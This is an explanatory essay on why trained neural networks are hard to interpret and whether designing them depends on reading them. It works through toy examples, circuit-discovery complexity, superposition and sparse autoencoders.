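# Why trained neural networks are hard to read, and whether designing them well depends on learning to read them

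## What a trained network is, and the two complaints about it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by doing arithmetic with many numbers called weights, or parameters. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them as it works through examples. They then stay fixed when people use the network. Neural networks sort images and run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

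Since at least 2013, researchers have made two complaints about these networks. The first is that the people who build a network cannot say what it has learned. The second is that they therefore improve it by trial and error. Both complaints depend on what the weights do and which parts of a network people choose.

### From weights to an answer

A network is made of layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers by weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Each unit in a layer is called a neuron. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −4, and a learned constant, called its bias, of 1. Given the inputs 3 and 1, it computes 3×2 + 1×(−4) + 1 = 3. Given 1 and 2, it computes 1×2 + 2×(−4) + 1 = −5. A common nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron outputs 3 in the first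 case and 0 in the second. This output is called the neuron's activation. Activations change with the input even though the weights stay the same.

Real layers do this for thousands of neurons at once. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the standard layer of neurons in a language model as

max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the incoming list of numbers, W₁ is a grid of weights with one column per neuron, b₁ holds the neurons' biases, and max(0, ·) is the ReLU. The second grid, W₂, with its own biases b₂, turns the activations back into a list the same length as x. The model that Shazeer trained had 24 such layers, each with 768 entries in x and 3,072 neurons, which makes about 4.7 million weights in the two grids. Without a nonlinear function such as the ReLU between them, multiplying by W₁ and then by W₂ would be the same as multiplying once by a single combined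 grid, so a hundred layers could compute no more than one.

Training finds the network's weights. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes training a network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using 1.3 million labelled examples. For each photograph, the network outputs a probability for every category, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. The paper uses cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

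A method called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

This is gradient descent. Zeiler and Fergus started with a learning rate of 0.01 and averaged the slopes over batches of 128 images, so each pass through the photographs took roughly 10,000 updates. They also carried over some of the motion from earlier steps, which is known as momentum. They made 70 passes, which took about twelve days on one graphics card. The procedure records no reason for any change, and a weight ends up at 0.013 or −0.2 through a long run of small steps.

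Today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a form convenient for trying to read a model. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. That list starts the token's residual stream, a vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, they compute how much to take from each of the tokens before it and add the result to its stream. Layers of neurons, built on Shazeer's formula or a variant of it, work on each token separately and typically have four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Because each layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original list plus everything the layers have added so far. After the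 last layer, a final multiplication turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token. GPT-3, the OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers.

### What people choose and what training settles

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." To specify how a model learns, people choose the architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations), the training data, the loss, the optimizer (the exact rule for turning slopes into steps), and many settings such as the learning rate and the batch size.

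Some of these choices are very specific. *ArchSpace* (2026), a paper on keeping records of architecture research, lists configurations for two current families of language model. Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one layer of full attention. Gated DeltaNet is a substitute for attention that needs less computation. OLMo3 also repeats a four-layer pattern, but its first three layers use ordinary attention restricted to a window of 4,096 tokens. A constant that governs how the model encodes word order is 10 million in Qwen3.5 and 500,000 in OLMo3. Researchers make other decisions during training. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, lowered their learning rate by hand whenever the error on held-out images stopped falling.

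Training sets the weights and determines whatever they come to represent. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review of the field that the first layer of an image network typically picks out edges at particular positions and angles, the second picks out small arrangements of edges, and later layers combine these into parts of objects and then whole objects. No engineer specified these features. In an older tradition in AI, programmers wrote both the symbols that stood for things in the world and the rules for reasoning about them, so anyone who wanted to know what a symbol meant could ask its author.

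Publishing everything about a network does not make its weights readable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model released with its training data, code, logs and snapshots of the weights taken during training. An outsider can look up every decision its developers made, down to the order of the 5.5 trillion tokens of initial training text. The outsider can also download the finished weights of the larger version, but these are 32 billion unlabeled numbers.

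### The two complaints

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the first complaint by contrasting language models with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. When a language model summarises a financial document, Amodei writes, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake after being right many times. He quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Their makers set the conditions, and training produces the detailed structure.

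This complaint is easy to overstate, because a developer can print every weight and activation and knows exactly which multiplications produced a given answer. But the developer doesn't know which numbers stand for what, or what the multiplications accomplish. Interpretability is the study of these questions. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

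The second complaint is that builders improve networks by trial and error. In 2012 an image network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the field's main contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. The next year, Zeiler and Fergus wrote that there was still little insight into how such networks did so well, and that without it "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". They offered their paper as a remedy, and in it they revised Krizhevsky's design using pictures of what its inner layers responded to. In 2017 Ali Rahimi, another researcher, compared the field's habits to alchemy.

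Shazeer's paper, which compares eight versions of the transformer's layer of neurons, is a good example of the practice. Three versions use the formula given above with different nonlinear functions. The other five add a gate, which means that the layer multiplies its input by two separate grids of weights and then uses one result to scale the other, number by number. Since a gate needs a third grid, Shazeer cut the number of neurons in the gated versions from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total number of weights and the amount of computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, the plain ReLU layer had a loss of 1.677 on text held back from training. All five gated versions did better, and the best reached 1.633. In shorter runs, which Shazeer repeated four times to measure chance variation, the best gated layer beat the plain one by about ten times the usual variation. The comparison was careful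 and the improvement was real, but Shazeer credited it, "as all else, to divine benevolence", and offered no explanation of why gates help.

Builders adopted the gated layer anyway. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists SwiGLU, one of Shazeer's variants, among the standard parts of its models, and Meta's Llama 3 uses it too. Six years after the original experiment, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons for the gated layer's success as "poorly understood" and tries to provide one.

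Trial and error is also used at much larger scale. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of the later stages of training Olmo 3 several times, with different learning rates and other settings. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, calls the general method "guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup in ways that might help, and train again. Goodfire was founded to develop and apply interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing the current method.

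### Three claims in one sentence

The 2013 sentence on trial and error packs together three claims that call for different evidence.

The opacity claim is that trained networks are hard to read. It is about the finished network, and researchers can test it by proposing what some weights or activations stand for, then changing them and checking whether the proposal correctly predicts what the network does.

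The trial-and-error claim is that researchers choose such things as a network's architecture, data mix or learning rate without principles to guide them. One can check this against the history of those choices, without looking inside any network.

The dependence claim is that design will remain trial and error until people can read the networks they train. This is a causal claim, and it does not follow from the other two. Networks could be opaque and their design haphazard for unrelated reasons, or for a shared reason that would remain even if people could read networks better.

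Shazeer's gates show how one complaint could be answered without the other. Shazeer had no explanation for why models with gates reach a lower loss. A complete reading of one trained model would show what its gates compute, but it might not explain why training gets further with gates than without them, because that depends on how training arrives at the weights as well as on the weights themselves. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* therefore studies how gates change the course of training. If such an explanation succeeded, it would make one design choice more principled but leave the finished networks about as hard to read as before.

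Goodfire's essay argues that the ability to design a model intentionally is "fundamentally gated on our ability to interpret models". It uses "design" to mean controlling what a model learns from each piece of training data, for instance letting it learn arithmetic from a text without also learning the text's manner of speaking. Choosing a type of layer because it gives a lower loss is a different task, and it may not require reading the network even if controlling what the model learns does. Goodfire exempts scaling laws from its description of model-building as guesswork. These formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, predict how the loss will fall as a model and its training data grow, and using them doesn't require interpreting the model's weights.

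## What the weights show and what they leave out

Having a network's weights and understanding them come apart even in a network with two neurons, where all the weights fit on one line.

### Same answers, different methods

Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise, with 1 standing for "on" and 0 for "off". Either of these networks does the job:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

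B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Network A's first neuron counts how many of the two inputs are on by adding them. Its second neuron outputs zero until the total passes 1, and then outputs the excess. The last step subtracts twice the excess from the total. When both inputs are on, the total is 2 and the excess is 1, so the output is 2 − 2×1 = 0.

Network B compares its two inputs. Its first neuron measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, and its second measures how far x₂ exceeds x₁. At most one of these values is nonzero, so their sum is the distance between the inputs.

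| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | A's two neurons | A's output | B's two neurons | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B give the same outputs on all four on/off inputs, so neither a test nor a training loss that uses only those inputs can distinguish them. But at (2, 0), A gives 0 and B gives 2. They also disagree at (0.5, 0.5).

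In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside. The explanation "It measures the distance between the inputs" is behaviourally faithful to network A on the four on/off inputs, but A doesn't work that way. Such a mistake matters in practice when people use a network on inputs unlike those in its training data, because what the network does there depends on its method.

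In this case, the weights in the formulas are enough for a reader to work out that A counts and B compares. The weights don't contain those descriptions, so the reader has to supply them after recognising x₁ + x₂ − 1 as the amount by which a total exceeds 1. That is easy with two neurons, but a single layer of a language model can have millions of weights, and its inputs are not labelled "on" and "off".

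### Many sets of weights for one function

Weights that look different can also compute the same function. Swapping network A's two neurons, along with all their weights, leaves the output unchanged for every input, because addition does not depend on order. A layer with n neurons has n! such orderings (n × (n−1) × … × 1). For the 3,072 neurons in one of Shazeer's layers, that number has more than 9,000 digits. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) summarizes these symmetries and notes that in a network with several hidden layers, the number of orderings for each layer is multiplied by the others.

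ReLU neurons can also be rescaled without changing the network's function. If a neuron's input weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number a, its activation is multiplied by a too, and multiplying its output weight by 1/a cancels the effect. With a = 2, the second neuron of network A becomes ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) and its output weight changes from −2 to −1. The output weight alone therefore can't tell us how strongly that neuron lowers the output.

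Which changes are harmless depends on the architecture. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that reordering works with any nonlinear function but that scaling fails with many of them, including the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions common in older networks. With tanh, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together is still harmless. The gated layers in current language models still allow some scaling, because a builder can enlarge the weights on the branch that skips the nonlinear function and shrink the output weights to match.

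The weights of an attention layer can change in even more ways without affecting its output. The layer computes a score for how much one token should take from another by multiplying the first token's list of numbers by one grid of weights and the second token's list by another, then combining the results. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that, in the standard form of attention, multiplying the first grid by the inverse of any invertible matrix and making a matching change to the second leaves every score the same. Only the product of the two grids affects the scores, so a single entry in either has no fixed meaning.

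These symmetries are a fairly weak reason for calling networks unreadable. Researchers know exactly what they are and can cancel many of them, for instance by scaling every ReLU neuron's incoming weights to a standard length. But because of the symmetries, researchers can't interpret a weight by its position in the table or its size alone. Nor can they compare two separately trained networks entry by entry, even if the networks compute the same thing, without first working out which neurons correspond.

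### A weight depends on what it connects

In the first layer of an image network, each weight connects a pixel to a neuron. Displaying a neuron's incoming weights as a small picture often reveals an edge. Deeper in the network, each weight connects one neuron to another. A weight of 0.8 means that when the first neuron is active, the second becomes more active. This helps only someone who already knows what both neurons respond to.

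*Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer produces from a programmer's code. In a 2022 essay on Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the insides of neural networks, Chris Olah extended the comparison, likening the architecture to the processor that runs the program, the activations to the contents of memory, and neurons, or combinations of them, to variables. An instruction to add the contents of two memory locations explains little to a reader who doesn't know what those locations hold, so on this view the first job is to find the variables. The comparison is a little generous to neural networks because, unlike compiled programs, they were never translated from a readable version.

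Nonlinear functions add a further complication. For inputs of zero or more, the formula for network A reduces to one of two simpler ones:

x₁ + x₂, if the total is at most 1

2 − x₁ − x₂, if the total is above 1

Raising x₁ slightly from (0.2, 0.3) increases the output, but raising it slightly from (0.8, 0.9) decreases it. The weights are the same in both cases, but the second neuron is off at the first point and on at the second, so whether x₁ pushes the output up or down depends on the inputs.

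With two neurons, one can list all the cases. A layer of 3,072 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁷² patterns of on and off, a number with 925 digits, and each pattern that occurs gives the layer its own simple formula. Many patterns never occur, but those that do are still far too many to list. In a transformer, how much information attention moves between tokens also depends on the text, so the route by which a weight affects the answer can change from one sentence to the next.

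Interpretability researchers want a description of a network that holds for every input, as a program's source code does. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats the weights as the natural place to look for one, because they don't change with the input. It adds that this is difficult because a single neuron typically contributes to several features, in ways that vary with context.

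### How hard is it to find the parts that matter?

One response is to search for a circuit, a small part of the network that does a particular job. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how much computation this search takes. They treated a circuit as a subset of the network's neurons and called it sufficient if it reproduces the network's output with all the other neurons removed.

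In network A, the first neuron alone gives the right answer, 1, on the input (1, 0). It is also right on (0, 0) and (0, 1), but on (1, 1) it gives 2, where the full network gives 0. So it is a sufficient circuit for three of the four on/off inputs, but not for the function as a whole. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it has to match the network only on particular inputs, and global if it has to match on every possible input.

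Their main results concern whether a network contains a sufficient circuit with no more than a given number of neurons. Even for a single input, this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no method can quickly find one in every network unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Trying every subset of neurons is impractical for large networks, since n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. The global version belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means establishing that it agrees with the network on every input.

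Adolfi and colleagues show that finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network. They also show that accepting a slightly larger circuit does not remove the difficulty, because no fast method can guarantee finding one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding the smallest set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is hard in the same way.

Some related problems can be solved quickly. One is finding all the neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another. A second is finding a sufficient circuit for a given input, together with one neuron that the circuit needs. An algorithm can do this by removing neurons from the whole network one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal is sufficient, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. But the circuit may still contain many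 neurons that contribute nothing.

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced an automated method that removes components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal has little effect on the network's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a method this fast probably doesn't find the smallest circuits and is better suited to the easier problem. They think this helps explain why circuits that look right on a test set often fail elsewhere, and why different methods disagree about the same network.

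These results, however, are about the worst case. They rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to succeed on every network, including networks built to encode a hard puzzle, but they don't show that trained networks are impossible to understand. Gradient descent may produce networks with enough regular structure to make the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the experimental evidence so far points the other way. They also note that one can translate the single-input problems into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that is also hard in the worst case but that existing programs often handle well.

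Another, more basic reason for caution about what the results mean is that the smallest sufficient circuit is only a list of neurons. Someone who had the list would still have to work out what the neurons do, and a person could understand a network quite well without it. Chip designers are in a similar position. Deciding whether two logic circuits always give the same output is intractable in the worst case, but they routinely do it for designs they understand.

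### The microprocessor study

Neuroscientists often assume that they don't understand the brain mainly because they lack data. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip of this kind, for which the data are complete and the correct explanation is already known, to see whether the methods would recover that explanation.

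Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 main transistors and their connections, and built a simulator that tracks the state of every wire. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulator and treated the three games as behaviours of an animal.

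Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference to any game, and disabling 1,560 others stopped all three. Another 186 were necessary for exactly one game. A neuroscientist who found cells like these might conclude that some were dedicated to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one game happened to need at startup.

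They then looked at how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few were much more active at particular brightness levels, as neurons in the visual system can be, although none of the examples had any direct role in setting brightness. Next they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The matches were real but explained little about how the chip processes information.

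Jonas and Kording judged the methods by whether they recovered the chip's known hierarchy, which electrical engineering students routinely learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small storage units called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, even with unlimited data.

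The result is strong evidence that complete data and the ability to disable any part are not enough to understand a system. It is weaker evidence about whether neural networks can be understood. The chip has a clean hierarchy because people designed it in layers they could manage, and a trained network may have no such hierarchy. But the test was also demanding for the methods, because starting up a video game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have taught them more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, and that someone who already knew the chip contained adders could have searched for them. They think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not "given the approaches they are currently taking".

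The warning about ablation bears most directly on interpretability. The second neuron in network A computes how far the total of its inputs exceeds 1. Removing it changes only the answer for (1, 1), so an observer could reasonably call it the "both on" neuron. That label works on the four on/off inputs, but it fails at (2, 0), where the neuron is active with only one input on, because the label describes which tests the neuron affected rather than what it computes.

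### A short recipe and a long result

Even before the chip study, some neuroscientists saw artificial networks as a test of what understanding would require. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observed that we know every connection in such a network, how every neuron behaves, the rule that trained it and every example it has seen, yet we still have to ask what it would mean to understand how it computes.

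Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand a good deal about how to build and train neural networks, but not about how the trained networks work. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn what those lines do. But the trained network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

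Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that people need a compact description of something to understand it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similar set of rules for Go, despite a long history of instructional books, and any small set leaves out a great deal that matters. Recognising objects is more like Go, they argue, because it draws on many facts that don't follow from any general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network with as much knowledge of the world has to store those facts. Lillicrap and Kording cite work on shrinking image networks, which at the time could not readily be reduced below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and add that the shrunken networks were no easier to understand.

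If they are right, no short account could replace a capable network and perform as well. Researchers might still understand the network in other ways. A dictionary can't be condensed to a page, but its readers know how it is organised and can look up any word. Similarly, a researcher might explain how a network stores facts about objects without listing the facts, or explain one ability completely and leave the rest. Researchers have since recovered the entire algorithm behind a few narrow abilities in small networks.

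There is also some evidence that networks compress what they learn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at that point, as if a compact method had replaced a long list of answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that explaining networks mechanistically could not succeed unless this were true.

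Lillicrap and Kording also argue that someone who wants to change a system gets much more use from its learning rule, architecture and loss than from its finished weights, and that the methods of 2019 for looking inside networks were far from useful for improving performance. The second claim was too sweeping, since Zeiler and Fergus had used such a method to revise an image network six years earlier. The first is more plausible, but it doesn't distinguish knowing a recipe from knowing why it works. Anyone can copy Shazeer's gated layer without knowing why it helps. A short recipe makes it easy to try changes, but designers still need trial and error to find out which ones help.

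### What complete access is good for

Chris Olah argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that artificial neural networks are far easier to study than brains. A neuroscientist can record only some neurons, for a limited time and with noise, and even a complete map of the brain's connections would not show how strong they are. With an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron on millions of inputs, return to the same neurons later, switch any of them off, or edit a single weight. Different researchers can also study the same network. Those who work on InceptionV1, an image network from Google, share a catalogue of neurons they understand fairly well, including one that detects cars.

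Image networks have a further advantage because they reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so a researcher who understands one edge detector understands all its copies. By Olah's count, this leaves only about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with roughly 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain, so a small team can look at every distinct neuron in those layers.

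These advantages are real, but only people who hold the weights have them, which for the leading commercial models means the companies that built them. But nearly all the same advantages applied to the simulated chip, where Jonas and Kording could record every transistor, rerun any game and disable whatever they liked. Four years after Olah's note, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* still described research on the mechanisms inside networks as "pre-paradigmatic", with many interesting findings and little agreement on a framework for them.

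Access to a network makes it easy to test an idea that a researcher already has. Someone who suspects that the network might be either A or B can find out by running it on one input, (2, 0). But access does not give anyone the idea of counting or comparing in the first place. Jonas and Kording make the same point about the brain, arguing that if scientists had a way to guess the right structure, testing the guess would be fairly easy.

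*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Complete access to the network helps most with testing. Splitting is difficult because the obvious parts are neurons, attention heads and layers, which people chose when they designed the architecture, before any training. The paper reviews evidence that none of these is a reliable unit of meaning. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some of what a language model represents seems to be spread over more than one layer.

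## How a network could store more concepts than it has neurons

One neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds strongly to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah and colleagues made it a standard example in *Zoom In* (2020), an article about tracing the connections between neurons. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to only one thing monosemantic. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives the usual reading that two unrelated concepts probably ended up in the same neuron, since nobody has found a property that cats and cars share and the neuron detects. Some researchers disputed this reading in 2026.

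Language models have such neurons too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 study by Mor Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model each responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average. Such neurons also make the weights harder to read, since a weight from the cat-and-car neuron to the next layer might help that layer recognise cats, cars, or both.

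The leading explanation since 2020 has been the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 3,072 neurons produces a list of 3,072 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. A feature, such as "this is a car", is a direction in that space. If every feature had its own neuron, the layer could hold at most 3,072 features. According to the hypothesis, training finds many more directions, which overlap a little, so each neuron helps represent several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a network as a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which each feature would have its own neuron.

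### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested whether this could happen at all by training networks on made-up features, so that they knew exactly what there was to store. Each input x is a list of features. A feature is zero most of the time, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a grid of weights W to get a shorter list, Wx, and then tries to recover the original with the same grid turned on its side, written Wᵀ:

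x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and the biases b to minimize the squared differences between x′ and x, with more weight on features that the experimenters marked as important. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the smaller space.

Suppose there are three features and only two dimensions. The network could give two of the features perpendicular directions and drop the third. It could also keep all three, with their directions spread like spokes at 120 degrees. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. With directions of length 1, an active feature of strength 1 adds 1 to its own reading and −½, the cosine of 120 degrees, to each of the others. With the biases at zero, the readings are:

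| Active features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

When only one feature is active, the false readings are all negative, so the ReLU removes them. When two are active, each reads back at half its proper strength. When all three are active, their contributions cancel and the stored point is the same as when none are active, so no method of reading could distinguish the two cases.

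If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of inputs. Dropping one feature would lose it on 1% of inputs. The average squared error, which training reduces, is about 0.00015 for the three spokes and 0.01 for dropping a feature, so dropping a feature produces about 66 times as much error as packing in all three.

Packing helps because the features are rarely active. If each is active with probability p, dropping one gives a loss of p, while arranging them as spokes gives a loss of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Making the features ten times rarer therefore cuts the loss from dropping one tenfold and the loss from collisions about a hundredfold. When p is above roughly 46%, collisions are so common that dropping a feature is better.

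But storing more features than dimensions reduces the error only with the ReLU. Without it, the two false readings of −½ remain whenever a single feature is active, and the average squared error at p = 1% rises to about 0.015, more than the error from dropping a feature. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks without a ReLU, the networks never kept more features than they had dimensions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out an even smaller case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of theory and experiments. Two features share one dimension, one stored as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. A ReLU reader makes an error only when both features are active. A linear reader, which can only multiply and add, recovers at most half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. Many researchers test for a concept by fitting a linear reader,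 called a probe, to a model's activations, but a poor score doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

When features were active on most inputs, the trained toy networks stored only the most important ones. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in arrangements such as triangles and pentagons, with abrupt switches from one to another. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds a false reading of +0.31 to each of its neighbours, which the ReLU alone cannot remove. The networks reduced these false readings with a slightly negative bias. The bias also reduced the true readings, so the networks lengthened the directions to compensate.

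Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce superposition. But they thought the geometric shapes might be specific to their model, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### How much room there is

Two dimensions leave little choice of directions, but real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions, the length of the list x in Shazeer's language model, has room for only 768 directions that are all perpendicular to each other. It has room for far more if they can be slightly off perpendicular. The overlap between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For any one direction in that space, fewer than one in two million others have an overlap with it above 0.2 or below −0.2. Someone adding directions one at a time and avoiding such overlaps could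 therefore place more than two million, with every pair within 12 degrees of perpendicular. The number that fits grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Small overlaps can still add up. With overlaps of 0.2, five active features could in the worst case produce a false reading of 1 for a sixth that is absent. The main limit on a layer is the number of features active at once. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 proof by Sumegha Garg and colleagues that the number of dimensions a linear reader needs grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the total number. A more elaborate reader that searches for the sparsest explanation of each input can work with a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of active features.

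Superposition would also put misleading numbers into the weights. In the three-spoke network, the grid WᵀW contains a −½ for each pair of different features. The features are unrelated, and the −½ is a by-product of squeezing them into two dimensions, but a reader could mistake it for a learned rule by which each feature suppresses the other two. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such numbers interference weights and see them as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model, as opposed to its behaviour on one example at a time.

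### Looking for the directions

If a layer stores its features this way, reading it requires finding the feature directions. In the toy network, these are the columns of W. For a language model, nobody has such a grid, or even a list of the features. The main tool for estimating the directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. It descends from sparse coding, which researchers used in the 1990s to break each photograph into a few basic patterns and to compare those patterns with the responses of cells in the visual system.

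The researcher first records the activations at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, for a very large number of tokens. The autoencoder has a dictionary of directions, usually many times more than the activations have dimensions. For each recorded list x, its first layer computes a strength fᵢ for every entry in the dictionary, using weights, a bias and a ReLU. Its second layer multiplies each direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant, to give a reconstruction x̂. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

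‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths and so discourages using many entries at once. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents training from lowering the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The number λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser description.

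Without the penalty, a dictionary this large could rebuild the activations in infinitely many ways. Researchers hope that if the model's own features are rare, their directions will give the shortest descriptions, and training will settle on them. But the penalty also shrinks the strengths. If x consists of one feature with a strength of 1 and a direction of length 1, the quantity above is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9 even if it has found exactly the right direction. Barez and colleagues describe several later designs that avoid this shrinkage, including one that keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

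*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Earlier work at Anthropic had used a one-layer transformer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on much larger models. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token.

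Many of the entries were easy to describe. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to neuroscience, tourist attractions, sarcasm or errors in code. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, though the autoencoders had been trained only on text. Raising or lowering an entry's strength also changed what Claude wrote in a way that fitted the entry's description. This is better evidence than a list of matching examples, because it shows that the direction affects the model's behaviour. But Shi and colleagues point out that these examples were selected because they worked, and that the strengths were tuned by hand.

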